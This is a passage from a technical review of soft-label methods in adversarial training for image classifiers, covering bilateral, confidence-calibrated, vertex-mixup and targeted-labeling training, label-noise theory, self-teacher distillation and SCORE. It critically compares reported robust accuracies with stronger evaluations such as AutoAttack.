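Changing the label added about twelve points of robust accuracy to single-step training, and plain label smoothing accounted for ten of them. Wang and Zhang trained their best network for longer, with a perturbation budget of 4 pixel levels, and tested it at 8. It reached 92.9% clean accuracy, 66.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 59.3% under a 1,000-step attack.

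This gain disappeared when Croce and Hein tested two of Wang and Zhang's networks with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.35% and 26.93%, while the copied-label network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04%. The two bilateral networks have 92.8% clean accuracy, under six points higher than the copied-label network, but their robust accuracy is about 15 and 17 points lower. The labels may have contributed to this loss, but the single-step attack and the smaller training budget probably did too.

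### Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, object to the confidence that the copied label demands. A network that must be certain of "cat" right up to the edge of the budget has no sensible way to continue that pattern outside it, and attackers can often find adversarial examples just past the edge. Their label therefore fades from one-hot to uniform as the perturbation $\delta$ grows:

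$$t = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

$K$ is the number of classes and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any colour value. With $\rho = 10$, the value that Stutz and colleagues use, the label approaches uniform quickly as the perturbation grows. At an eighth of the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.263, so cat gets 0.337 and every other class gets 0.074. At half the budget, cat gets 0.101 and the others 0.0999, and at the full budget all ten classes get 0.1. An adversarial example that uses most of its budget has a label that carries almost no information about its class. The network learns the classes from the other half of each batch, which consists of clean images with one-hot labels.

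A network trained like this only needs to have low confidence on attacked images, even if it misclassifies them. At test time, the classifier rejects any image for which its highest probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. (Other designs add a class for rejected images.) They also change the training attack to maximise the network's confidence in any wrong class, since a wrong answer at low confidence no longer helps the attacker.

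They prove that the softer label can recover accuracy where copied labels contradict each other. Their example has two points on a line, exactly $\epsilon$ apart and from different classes. Copied labels assign each point the other's label as well as its own, so the best classifier gives both the same answer and gets the rarer point wrong. With the fading label, the perturbed copies have a uniform target, so the clean labels decide and the classifier gets both points right. The proof covers only clean error. An attacker who moves the first point onto the second still gets the second point's class, and no threshold can reject that input without also rejecting the genuine example there.

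On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, training with softened labels reached 89.9% clean accuracy without rejection, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training and 80.6% for adversarial training with copied labels. Training with copied labels on half-clean batches reached 83.4%, so softening the labels added about 6.5 points.

Stutz and colleagues tested robustness with seven attacks, using up to 50 random restarts, and counted the worst result for each image. Several of the attacks were adaptive and directly maximised confidence in a wrong class. The fading label did slightly worse against the attack used in training, with an error of 68.4% on attacked images that passed the threshold, compared with 62.7% for copied labels on half-clean batches and 59.9% for copied labels on fully adversarial batches. It did much better against kinds of attack not used in training. When the attacker's limit was the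 total squared change to the image, its error was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for the half-clean baseline. When the attacker could change only ten pixels, the errors were 23.0% and 74.4%.

These error rates leave out rejected inputs, so they cannot be compared directly with ordinary robust accuracy. AutoAttack, which appeared later, counts any misclassification as a success, whereas an attack on this classifier must also pass the rejection threshold.

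### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, start from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable feature and many faint ones, and add a shortage of data. In a small training sample some faint features will look as dependable as the reliable one by luck. Adversarial training then trusts those features and drives the weights on the remaining faint features to zero. If $c$ of the $d$ faint features look reliable by luck, the weights that give the least noisy predictions on new data are not zero but

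$$w = \frac{c}{cd + 2c + 1}$$

for each of the remaining ones. With 10 lucky features out of 100, that is about 0.01 each, when all the weights add up to 1. Lee and colleagues call the training error adversarial feature overfitting. The theorem counts only the noise in the prediction, though. Weight on faint features also lowers the average margin, and the theorem leaves that cost out.

Their remedy is a softer label on a wider range of images. The method finds a perturbation $\delta$ with PGD and extends it to a point beyond the budget, the adversarial vertex $x + \gamma\delta$, with $\gamma = 2$ on CIFAR-10. It then draws a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixes both the images and their labels:

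$$\hat{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)(x + \gamma\delta), \qquad \hat{t} = \alpha\,\phi(y, 1) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(y, 0.1)$$

The function $\phi(y, \lambda)$ gives the true class $\lambda$ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes, $\phi(y, 0.1)$ is uniform, so cat receives $0.1 + 0.9\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixed image is the ordinary adversarial example, and its label is 0.55 for cat and 0.05 for each other class. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the perturbation is half as large and cat gets 0.775. At the full budget, Stutz and colleagues' label gives cat only 0.1, while this one gives it 0.55, so the network still has to give the right answer under attack.

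Lee and colleagues compared their method with PGD training and with plain label smoothing that assigns 0.8 to the true class, using a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD with margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, copied label | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| PGD, smoothed label | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

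The margin loss in the last column is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. Switching to this loss barely changes the first two rows but lowers the third by nearly five points, which cuts its advantage over plain smoothing from seven points to three. Lee and colleagues noticed this and wrote that the method "may not be able to withstand other types of attacks". They also saw robust overfitting in the PGD network from halfway through training, so early stopping would probably close some of the gap.

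Lee and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on Adversarial Vertex Mixup, so the closest evidence comes from related methods. They combined their method with Feature Scatter, which crafts perturbations from the relations between images in a batch, and reported 82.31% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Changing one of the label settings from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced this to 57.67%, a surprisingly large drop for a small change in the labels. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 36.64% for Feature Scatter alone, against a reported 60.6%. They also tested another method that interpolates images and labels adversarially, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. The published robust accuracies for Adversarial Vertex Mixup are probably too high as well, though nobody can say by how much without running the attack.

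### Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training

The simplest of the four formulas gives some weight to the class that the attack aimed at. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, pick a target class at random, take a single step towards it, and set the label to

$$t = (1-\epsilon)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \epsilon\,\text{onehot}(y_{\text{target}})$$

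The same $\epsilon$ sets both the size of the perturbation, on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the weight on the target class. When a cat image is perturbed toward dog at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the label is 0.969 for cat, 0.031 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. The training runs drew $\epsilon$ at random between 0 and 0.025, so the target class never got more than 2.5% of the weight.

The reasoning comes from the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. If a perturbation towards "dog" carries real information about dogs, a label of pure "cat" contradicts part of the image's content. Wang and Zhang's formula instead gives dog the least weight of any class. Both papers reported higher clean accuracy than training with copied labels, which suggests that where the extra probability goes may matter less than either theory implies.

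Laugros and colleagues tested the placement directly by training a 50-layer network in several ways on 100 ImageNet classes. They used both clean and adversarial images in every adversarial run and measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Training | Label on adversarial examples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 73.3% |
| Single step, no target class | Copied | 65.8% |
| Single step towards a random class | Copied | 68.3% |
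| Single step towards a random class | Smoothed | 67.1% |
| Single step towards a random class | Weight on the target class | 69.4% |

Their label beat plain smoothing by 2.3 points, although both moved the same share $\epsilon$ of the probability. Laugros and colleagues infer that softness alone doesn't explain the gain. The result favours their explanation, but it rests on one training run per method, and the margin over the copied label is only 1.1 points, which could easily be smaller than the random differences between runs.

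The method gives little protection against strong attacks. Under ten steps of PGD at a budget of about 10 levels, the network classified roughly 7% of images correctly, a tenth of its clean accuracy. It had trained only on single-step attacks with smaller budgets. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, which could hardly have made the result look better.

### How soft labels mislead an attack

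Under the $p - t$ rule, training with a soft label stops at a finite gap between logits. If the label is 0.55 for cat and 0.05 for every other class, that gap is $\ln(0.55/0.05) = 2.4$. The table compares the labels for the cat photograph after a perturbation of 8/255.

| Method | Cat | Dog | Each other class | Gap to the largest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied label | 1 | 0 | 0 | No limit |
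| Targeted Labeling | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Bilateral | 0.594 | 0.0002 | 0.036 or 0.066 | 2.2 |
| Confidence-Calibrated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Small gaps look like an advantage for the attacker, who has less distance to cover. In practice they can make the usual attack fail.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of label smoothing by leaving out adversarial training. They trained a wide 34-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a smoothing share of 0.9, which puts 0.19 on the true class and 0.09 on each of the others. The same network trained with one-hot labels scored 0% under PGD, so one would expect no robustness here either. The table compares the smoothed network with two adversarially trained networks.

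| Network | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | MultiTargeted | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 86.83% | 51.24% | 50.34% | 49.13% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 55.09% | 52.55% | 52.71% |
| Smoothed labels, clean images only | 94.74% | 74.83% | 25.02% | 0.15% |

MultiTargeted restarts the attack 18 times and aims at a different class each time. ODI restarts 20 times from points chosen to give very different logits. Both use the same number and size of steps as the PGD attack, yet the apparent robustness almost disappears under ODI. Against the two adversarially trained networks, they lower accuracy by only a point or two more than PGD does.

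Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient does not lead to them. Here the gradient points the wrong way rather than vanishing. PGD on the cross-entropy loss weights each logit's gradient by $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is the one-hot label. If a network gives 0.55 to cat and 0.05 to each of the other nine classes, the weight is −0.45 for cat and +0.05 for each wrong class. The attack then mainly lowers the cat logit and pushes weakly towards all nine wrong classes instead of concentrating on the one that is easiest to reach. If the network gave 0.60 to cat and 0.39 to dog, the weights would be −0.40 and +0.39, and the attack would push hard towards dog.

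Even an attack that uses only the logits of the correct class and its closest rival can fail. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Imbalanced Gradients* with a single input value that the attacker may raise or lower by 2. The correct logit falls steeply when the value rises, and the wrong logit climbs less steeply when the value falls. The attack follows the steeper slope and raises the value to +2, where the classifier is still right, although it would have succeeded at −2. Ma and colleagues found such conflicts in real networks and name label smoothing as a major cause. In four of the defences they examined, including Bilateral Adversarial Training and Feature Scatter, an attack that only tried to raise the highest wrong logit beat an attack on the full margin between the two logits. Their Margin Decomposition attack therefore works on each logit separately before attacking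 the full margin.

Croce and Hein's figures for the bilateral network with a reported 66.9% fit this explanation. Their improved PGD on the cross-entropy left its accuracy at 69.62%, and their gradient-free attack left it at 66.77%, but a version of PGD that targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn reduced it to 29.73%. Wang and Zhang had run the standard check for masking, which tests whether attacks crafted on other networks do less damage than attacks with full access to the defended one. Their network passed, so passing doesn't rule out masking.

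Networks trained with Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training are hard to attack, even with an attack designed for them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the confidence-maximising attack produced an error of 4.0% after 40 steps, 5.0% after 200 and 22.8% after 1,000. When it started from random points instead of the clean image, it reached only 5.2% even after 2,000 steps. The worst case over all seven attacks and their restarts was 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues take this difficulty as a sign that the network is harder to break, but it also means that their error rates are lower limits, and a better attack might raise them considerably.

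### What later work has kept

Researchers have continued to study rejection, with the fading label as a baseline. In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) compare their classifier with this baseline. They object that rejection methods also discard weakly perturbed images that the classifier could have got right, as one would expect from a label that has faded most of the way to uniform at an eighth of the perturbation budget.

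Of the labels in this section, only the simplest is still used in the strongest networks. The leading network on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, uses a fixed smoothing share of 0.1, which does not depend on the perturbation. This share corresponds to a gap of 4.5 between logits, much larger than the 0.75 gap of the network that fooled PGD, and the leading network's rank is based on tests with strong attacks, not PGD alone. Other work softens the label according to how difficult each example is.

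Newer papers also use smoothing, but with weaker tests. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) combines smoothed labels with PGD examples, random noise and a modified network. Its main result on CIFAR-10 is 77.08% clean accuracy and 67.96% robust accuracy, with robustness measured against a single-step attack. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, which was not trained on adversarial examples, scored 67.17% against a single-step attack and 0.15% against ODI. Dang and colleagues' network is probably far more robust because they train on PGD examples, but the single-step scores don't show that difference.

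## The copied label compared with the true label distribution

Label smoothing softens every label in the same way, whatever the perturbed image looks like. An ideal target would be the image's true label distribution, which is the probability of each class given that image. For a blurry photograph that most people would call a cat and some a dog, it might be 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that an attack changes this distribution while the copied label stays the same, and that the mismatch harms training as mislabelled images would. They think this mismatch explains robust overfitting.

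### How a shifted distribution becomes a wrong label

Dong, Liu and Shang treat an image's true label as a random draw from the image's true label distribution. The label assigned for training is wrong if it differs from this draw, and label noise is the share of wrong labels in the training set. They assume that annotators labeled the clean images without error, so those labels follow the true distribution.

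They measure the gap between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one distribution is 0.7 and 0.3 and the other is 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. They prove that, apart from a small sampling error, label noise is at least the average distance between the assigned and true distributions. Adversarial training creates a gap between the two because the attack changes the true distribution, but the copied label keeps the assigned distribution the same.

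In the paper's example, a training set contains many identical images that are certainly cats. The attack turns each into an image that is a cat with probability 0.9 and one of the other nine classes with probability 0.1. Among 100 labels drawn from the true distribution for these images, about 90 would be "cat" and 10 something else. Adversarial training labels all 100 "cat", so about 10 labels are wrong. Because the attack perturbs every image, a 10% shift in each distribution makes 10% of the labels in the whole set noisy.

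The arithmetic is right, but these wrong labels differ from ordinary mislabelling. When annotators mislabel 10 of 100 nearly identical cats, the labels conflict, and a network can fit them all only by memorising which images were mislabelled. The copied labels are all "cat", so a network that fits them becomes too confident about cats but has no exceptions to memorise. This error is a bias, whereas Dong, Liu and Shang explain overfitting through variance, the sensitivity of a network to accidents in its training data. Bias can also do harm, but a 10% shift need not have the same effect as 10% random errors.

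### The lower bound, term by term

The example simply assumes a shift. To prove that there must be one, Dong, Liu and Shang consider an attacker with a perfect classifier, which outputs the true distribution for every image. The attacker takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the original class's probability fastest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong labels then satisfies

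$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $q$, called data quality, is the average probability of a clean image's assigned class under its true label distribution. $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the original class's probability can change as the image changes. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability, where curvature is the rate at which its slope changes. The last term allows for sampling error in a set of $N$ images. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, it is only 0.006.

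When the attacker takes a step, the probability of the original class drops by roughly the step length times the slope. Curvature can reduce this drop by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, which gives the second term. The slope is unknown, so the proof bounds it from below. At the nearest image that certainly belongs to the class, the probability is at its maximum of 1, so the slope is zero. An image whose class has probability $p$ lies at least $(1-p)/L$ away from there, and the slope grows with distance at a rate of at least $\sigma_m$. The slope is therefore at least $\sigma_m(1-p)/L$, and multiplying this by the step length gives the first term.

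Only the first term of the bound is positive, and it contains the factor $1-q$. If every clean image is unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the first term is zero, so the bound is negative and gives no information. This is the case for the cats in the example, whose clean distribution is one-hot, so the theorem neither implies nor rules out the 10% shift there.

A two-class example shows why certainty protects an image. Suppose the attack lowers the true log-odds of the original class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other class's probability) by 1.

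| Probability before the attack | After the attack | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 0.9 | 0.768 | 0.132 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.017 |
| 0.999 | 0.9973 | 0.0017 |

The same attack creates over a hundred times as much mismatch on a fully ambiguous image as on a nearly certain one.

Nearly everyone agrees on the label of most CIFAR-10 images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected a distribution of human labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used these data to score each image. The score starts at 1, subtracts the share of people who chose the assigned class, and adds the share who chose the most popular other class. It is 0 if everyone chose the assigned class and 1 if another class ties with it. More than 80% of the test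 images score below 0.1, which means that at least nine in ten people chose the assigned class.

The minority of ambiguous images may still matter. Zhang and Evans found that the images that leading classifiers get wrong have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. The theorem could describe a real effect on a small part of the data.

The factor $\sigma_m$, the smallest curvature in any direction, is harder to defend. The theorem requires it to be above zero, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing one of them in a corner of the background probably does not change the probability of "cat". The smallest curvature is then close to zero, and so is the first term, however ambiguous the image. The proof also takes $\sigma_m$ from the region within the budget but applies it as far as the nearest certain image, which may lie far outside that region. Dong, Liu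 and Shang do not estimate any of these constants for real photographs.

### Training on a fixed set of perturbed images

Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In adversarial training the attack changes along with the network, so overfitting might come from that rather than from the labels. To remove this complication, Dong, Liu and Shang took 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one once with a ten-step PGD attack on a robust ResNet-18, and kept the copied labels. They then trained a wide 28-layer network on the result for 1,000 epochs, as if it were an ordinary dataset.

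The network overfitted markedly with perturbations of up to 16/255, but not without them. Random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting either, even at a size of 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable. They conclude that a perturbation causes overfitting only if it distorts the true label distribution.

The first comparison uses twice the usual budget, at which more images change in appearance. In the human evaluation by Bartoldson and colleagues, only about 7% of attacked test images were invalid at 8/255. The second comparison changes two things at once. A PGD perturbation contains patterns of other classes, as experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed, while random noise contains none. A network trained on the fixed set could learn that dog patterns go with the label "cat", which would mislead it on real dogs even if every person still saw a cat in the training image.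 This mismatch is between the label and the patterns a network can use, so it can occur without any change in what the image shows.

Dong, Liu and Shang also varied the factors in their bound and found that robust overfitting depended on the budget and on data quality, in line with earlier reports that it fades with small budgets or high-quality data. To measure quality, they trained ten robust networks and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities for each training image's class. This score also picks out the images that are easy for robust networks to classify, so the result fits equally well with the view that networks overfit by memorising hard examples.

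Another sign of noisy labels is double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. In ordinary training, researchers have seen double descent over epochs mainly when many labels are wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang continued adversarial training for far longer than usual, and the robust test error of their wide 28-layer network began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network fell and then rose, and the error of a small network only fell, as expected from ordinary training with noisy labels.

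Wrong labels can reduce robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when some training images were given random classes, error under a PGD attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while clean error rose much more slowly. It is less certain that a copied label acts like a random one.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiLIn* that adding wrong labels reduces robust overfitting, the opposite of what we would expect if wrong labels caused it. Their method flips the labels of a random share of training images before each epoch and then trains adversarially. The share starts at 5%, grows by a tenth of its value whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declines, and can reach 60%. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

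| Labels | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 48.09% | 43.30% | 4.79 |
| Smoothed by 0.1, in training only | 48.60% | 43.44% | 5.16 |
| Smoothed on the same rising schedule | 48.68% | 45.23% | 3.45 |
| Randomly flipped each epoch | 48.74% | 47.93% | 0.81 |

This is partly compatible with the label-noise theory. The flips change every epoch, so the labels each image receives average out over time. If the program flips 10% of labels evenly to the other nine classes, the average is 0.9 for the original class and 0.011 for each of the others, which matches the true distribution in the cat example. The flips might then be correcting the copied labels.

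The third row of the table is evidence against that explanation. Smoothing on the same schedule gives about the same average label and reduces the mismatch just as much, but it removed only a small part of the overfitting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from the variety of labels, because a network can't learn one fixed answer for an image whose label sometimes changes. They acknowledge that this explanation is only intuitive.

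*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a more direct test. The study shuffles the labels within an "unlearnable" set of training images, which contribute nothing robust that carries over to new images. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. Random labels on some of the other images gave a very different result. If overfitting comes from memorising images that teach the network nothing general, it matters little whether their labels are right, slightly wrong or completely wrong. A mismatch on the remaining images could still contribute to overfitting, but there is less for it to explain.

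### Whether a robust network can supply the true distribution

A better label might help even if the copied label is only one of several causes of overfitting. Nobody knows the true label distribution of an adversarial example, but Dong, Liu and Shang argue that a network trained adversarially on copied labels can estimate it.

Their lemma covers the training images with balls of radius $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is at least 1, and counts how many balls this takes. Call this covering number $M$. Images in the same ball have similar label distributions, so the average of their one-hot labels estimates the distribution for all of them, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a town. A network whose output cannot change quickly will give roughly this average. Its distance from the true distribution is then at most

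$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa K \ln(2/\delta)}{2\,(N/M)}} + \rho\epsilon\left(L + \frac{3K-2}{2K}\,L_\theta\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $L_\theta$ is an upper bound on how fast the network's output changes, and $\kappa$ sets the share of images the result covers, roughly $1 - 1/\kappa$.

The first term depends on $N/M$, the average number of images per ball. With ten classes, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 2$, which means the result covers about half the images, the term drops to 0.1 only if a ball holds about 3,700 images on average. That allows at most 13 balls for all of CIFAR-10. If each image needs its own ball, $M$ equals $N$ and the term is about 6. The bound then gives no information, because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

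Photographs seem to be much closer to the second case. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that in every CIFAR-10 class the two most distant images differ by the full pixel range in at least one colour value. It also found that giving each test image the class of its nearest training image gets about 82% of them wrong. (The paper's table lists this figure under "accuracy", but the text describes it as a high error rate, and the figure for the much harder CIFAR-100 is higher, at 95%.) Closeness in pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to whether two images share a class. Larger balls would hold more images, but the second term of the bound grows in proportion to the radius.

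The lemma also has an odd consequence on CIFAR-10, where its reasoning leads back to the copied label. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images of different classes are 54 levels apart, so they are still at least 38 levels apart after an attack has moved both. A ball with a radius of 8 levels spans only 16, so every such ball contains images of a single class, and the average of their labels is one-hot. Robust networks do give soft probabilities to attacked images, probably because they rely on patterns shared by images that are far apart in pixels and cannot fit every copied label with those patterns. Such probabilities may make good labels, but the lemma does not show why.

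### The adjusted self-teacher

The remedy takes two rounds of training. Dong, Liu and Shang first train a network adversarially with copied labels. They call this network a self-teacher because it has the same design as the network it will teach. They then train a new network on adversarial examples whose labels come mainly from the self-teacher's probabilities, after two adjustments.

One adjustment is the temperature $T$, which divides the teacher's logits $z_k$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The other is to mix the result with the copied label:

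$$t = \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{onehot}(y)$$

On CIFAR-10 their method set $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. Suppose the teacher gives an attacked cat 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.0125 for each other class. The temperature changes these to 0.455, 0.284 and 0.033, and mixing in the copied label gives 0.564 for cat, 0.227 for dog and 0.026 for each other class. If the attack had fooled the teacher into giving 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog, the final label would be 0.427 for cat and 0.364 for dog, so the copied label would put cat back in first place with dog close behind.

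Dong, Liu and Shang state two theorems to justify these adjustments. One says that some temperature brings the teacher's probabilities at least as close to the true distribution as they were without it, which is trivially true because $T = 1$ leaves them unchanged. Its proof also shows, more usefully, that for a correctly classified example some temperature makes the teacher's label at least as close to the true distribution as the copied label is. But the proof assumes that the clean image's true distribution is one-hot, and in that case the main term of their label-noise bound vanishes. The theorem on mixing makes the same assumption for misclassified examples.

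To find $T$ and $\lambda$, they attack a set of held-out images and choose the values that give the correct classes the highest average probability. They can't mix in the one-hot label here, because it already gives the correct class a probability of 1, so $\lambda = 0$ would always score best. Instead, they use the output of a network that has overfitted the training set. The method is called KD-AT-Auto, where KD-AT stands for adversarial training with knowledge distillation, which means learning from a teacher's output.

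However, this procedure does not measure the true label distribution of the perturbed images, because it treats the clean original's label as correct for an attacked held-out image. If an attack turned an image of a cat into one that is a cat with probability 0.9, the procedure would still count it as a cat every time. It therefore adjusts the teacher to match how often the original class can be recovered under attack. If the resulting labels work well, that is evidence that labels should not express more certainty than a robust network can reach on new images, but not that the right answer has changed.

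The labels work fairly well. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The middle row uses fixed settings from earlier work, $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Labels | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 82.67% | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Self-teacher, fixed settings | 82.89% | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
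| Self-teacher, KD-AT-Auto | 84.26% | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

At the last checkpoint, robust accuracy rose by more than seven points. Against a baseline with early stopping, which is the fair comparison, robust accuracy rose by 1.7 points and clean accuracy by 1.6. A wide 34-layer network gained 1.9 points of robust accuracy and 1.1 of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gains were 1.6 and 1.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, robust accuracy rose by 1.1 points but clean accuracy fell slightly.

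Soft labels can hide weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, but the gain also appears under attacks that don't use gradients. The best robust accuracy rose from 53.47% to 55.23% under Square Attack and from 55.76% to 57.74% under RayS, which uses only the network's decisions. Both gains are slightly larger than the one under AutoAttack.

With TRADES, which already has a soft target, the teacher raised the best robust accuracy only from 48.50% to 48.75% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.79% to 82.44%. The teacher seems to help mainly where the copied label was the target, which fits the idea that the copied label lacked softness.

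The method requires a full extra round of training. Dong, Liu and Shang also point out that it uses one temperature and one mixing share for the entire training set, so the labels may be well calibrated on average and still wrong for individual images. To check that shared settings are reasonable, they blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images in known proportions, so that the label distribution of each blend was known. The best temperature for most individual images fell between 0.5 and 1.5, so the best settings cluster, though not very tightly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) discusses this family of mixed labels and finds that there is still no unified account of why they raise the best robust accuracy and also reduce overfitting.

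### SCORE, a robust error that moves with the image

Where Dong, Liu and Shang replace the label, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change the definition of robust error. They write $p_d(y|x)$ for the true label distribution of an image and $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the network's output. The usual robust error compares the network's output on the perturbed image with the truth about the clean one:

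$$R_{\text{Madry}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares both at the same point:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a clean image and 0.7 for a perturbed version within the budget. A perfect network would output 0.7 for the perturbed image. Its usual error there would be 0.116, the divergence between 0.9 and 0.7, while its SCORE error would be zero. Under the usual definition, the true distribution is therefore not the most robust model of the data. Pang and colleagues regard this as a flaw that pushes networks to be too smooth and as one of the main causes of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In a small simulation with one input variable and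 two classes, training with the usual error produced a curve flatter than the true one, while training with SCORE recovered the true curve almost exactly.

The new definition removes the conflict in principle, because a network that outputs the true distribution everywhere has neither clean error nor SCORE error. Such a network might still not resist attacks. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input of one class looks like a clean input of the other, so the true distribution at that point favours the other class. A network could therefore have a SCORE error of zero and still get almost every attacked input wrong by its original label. Pang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the most probable class stays the same throughout the perturbation budget and only the probabilities may shift. Under that assumption, ordinary robust accuracy remains the right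 test.

### What SCORE training changes in practice

Nobody can compute $p_d(y|x')$ for photographs. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how it changes with the image by using generative models, but the estimates were too erratic for training. They turned to an indirect argument, which replaces the KL divergence with a true distance $\mathcal{D}$. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the truth at $x'$ to the network's output at $x'$ is at most the distance from the truth at $x'$ to the truth at $x$, plus the distance from there to the network's output. Averaging the worst cases gives

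$$\left|R^{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{Madry}} - C\right| \le R^{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{SCORE}} \le R^{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{Madry}} + C$$

where $C$ is the average largest change in the true distribution within the budget. This is the quantity that Dong, Liu and Shang try to bound from below when the distance is total variation. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be computed precisely for real data. If $C$ were close to zero on CIFAR-10, the two errors would be almost the same, and redefining the error would change very little.

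The bounds suggest an explanation of robust overfitting. Lowering the usual error helps at first, because it lowers the upper bound on the SCORE error. But a network that matches the true label distribution everywhere has a usual error of exactly $C$, so a network can get below $C$ only by departing from that distribution. In the simulation $C$ was about 0.12, and the SCORE error began to rise when the usual error reached that value. Pang and colleagues offer this explanation as an insight and do not call it conclusive.

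SCORE's argument is about labels, but its training method changes only the loss. It replaces the KL divergence in PGD training or TRADES with the squared error, $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$. In PGD training, the target $t$ is still the copied one-hot label.

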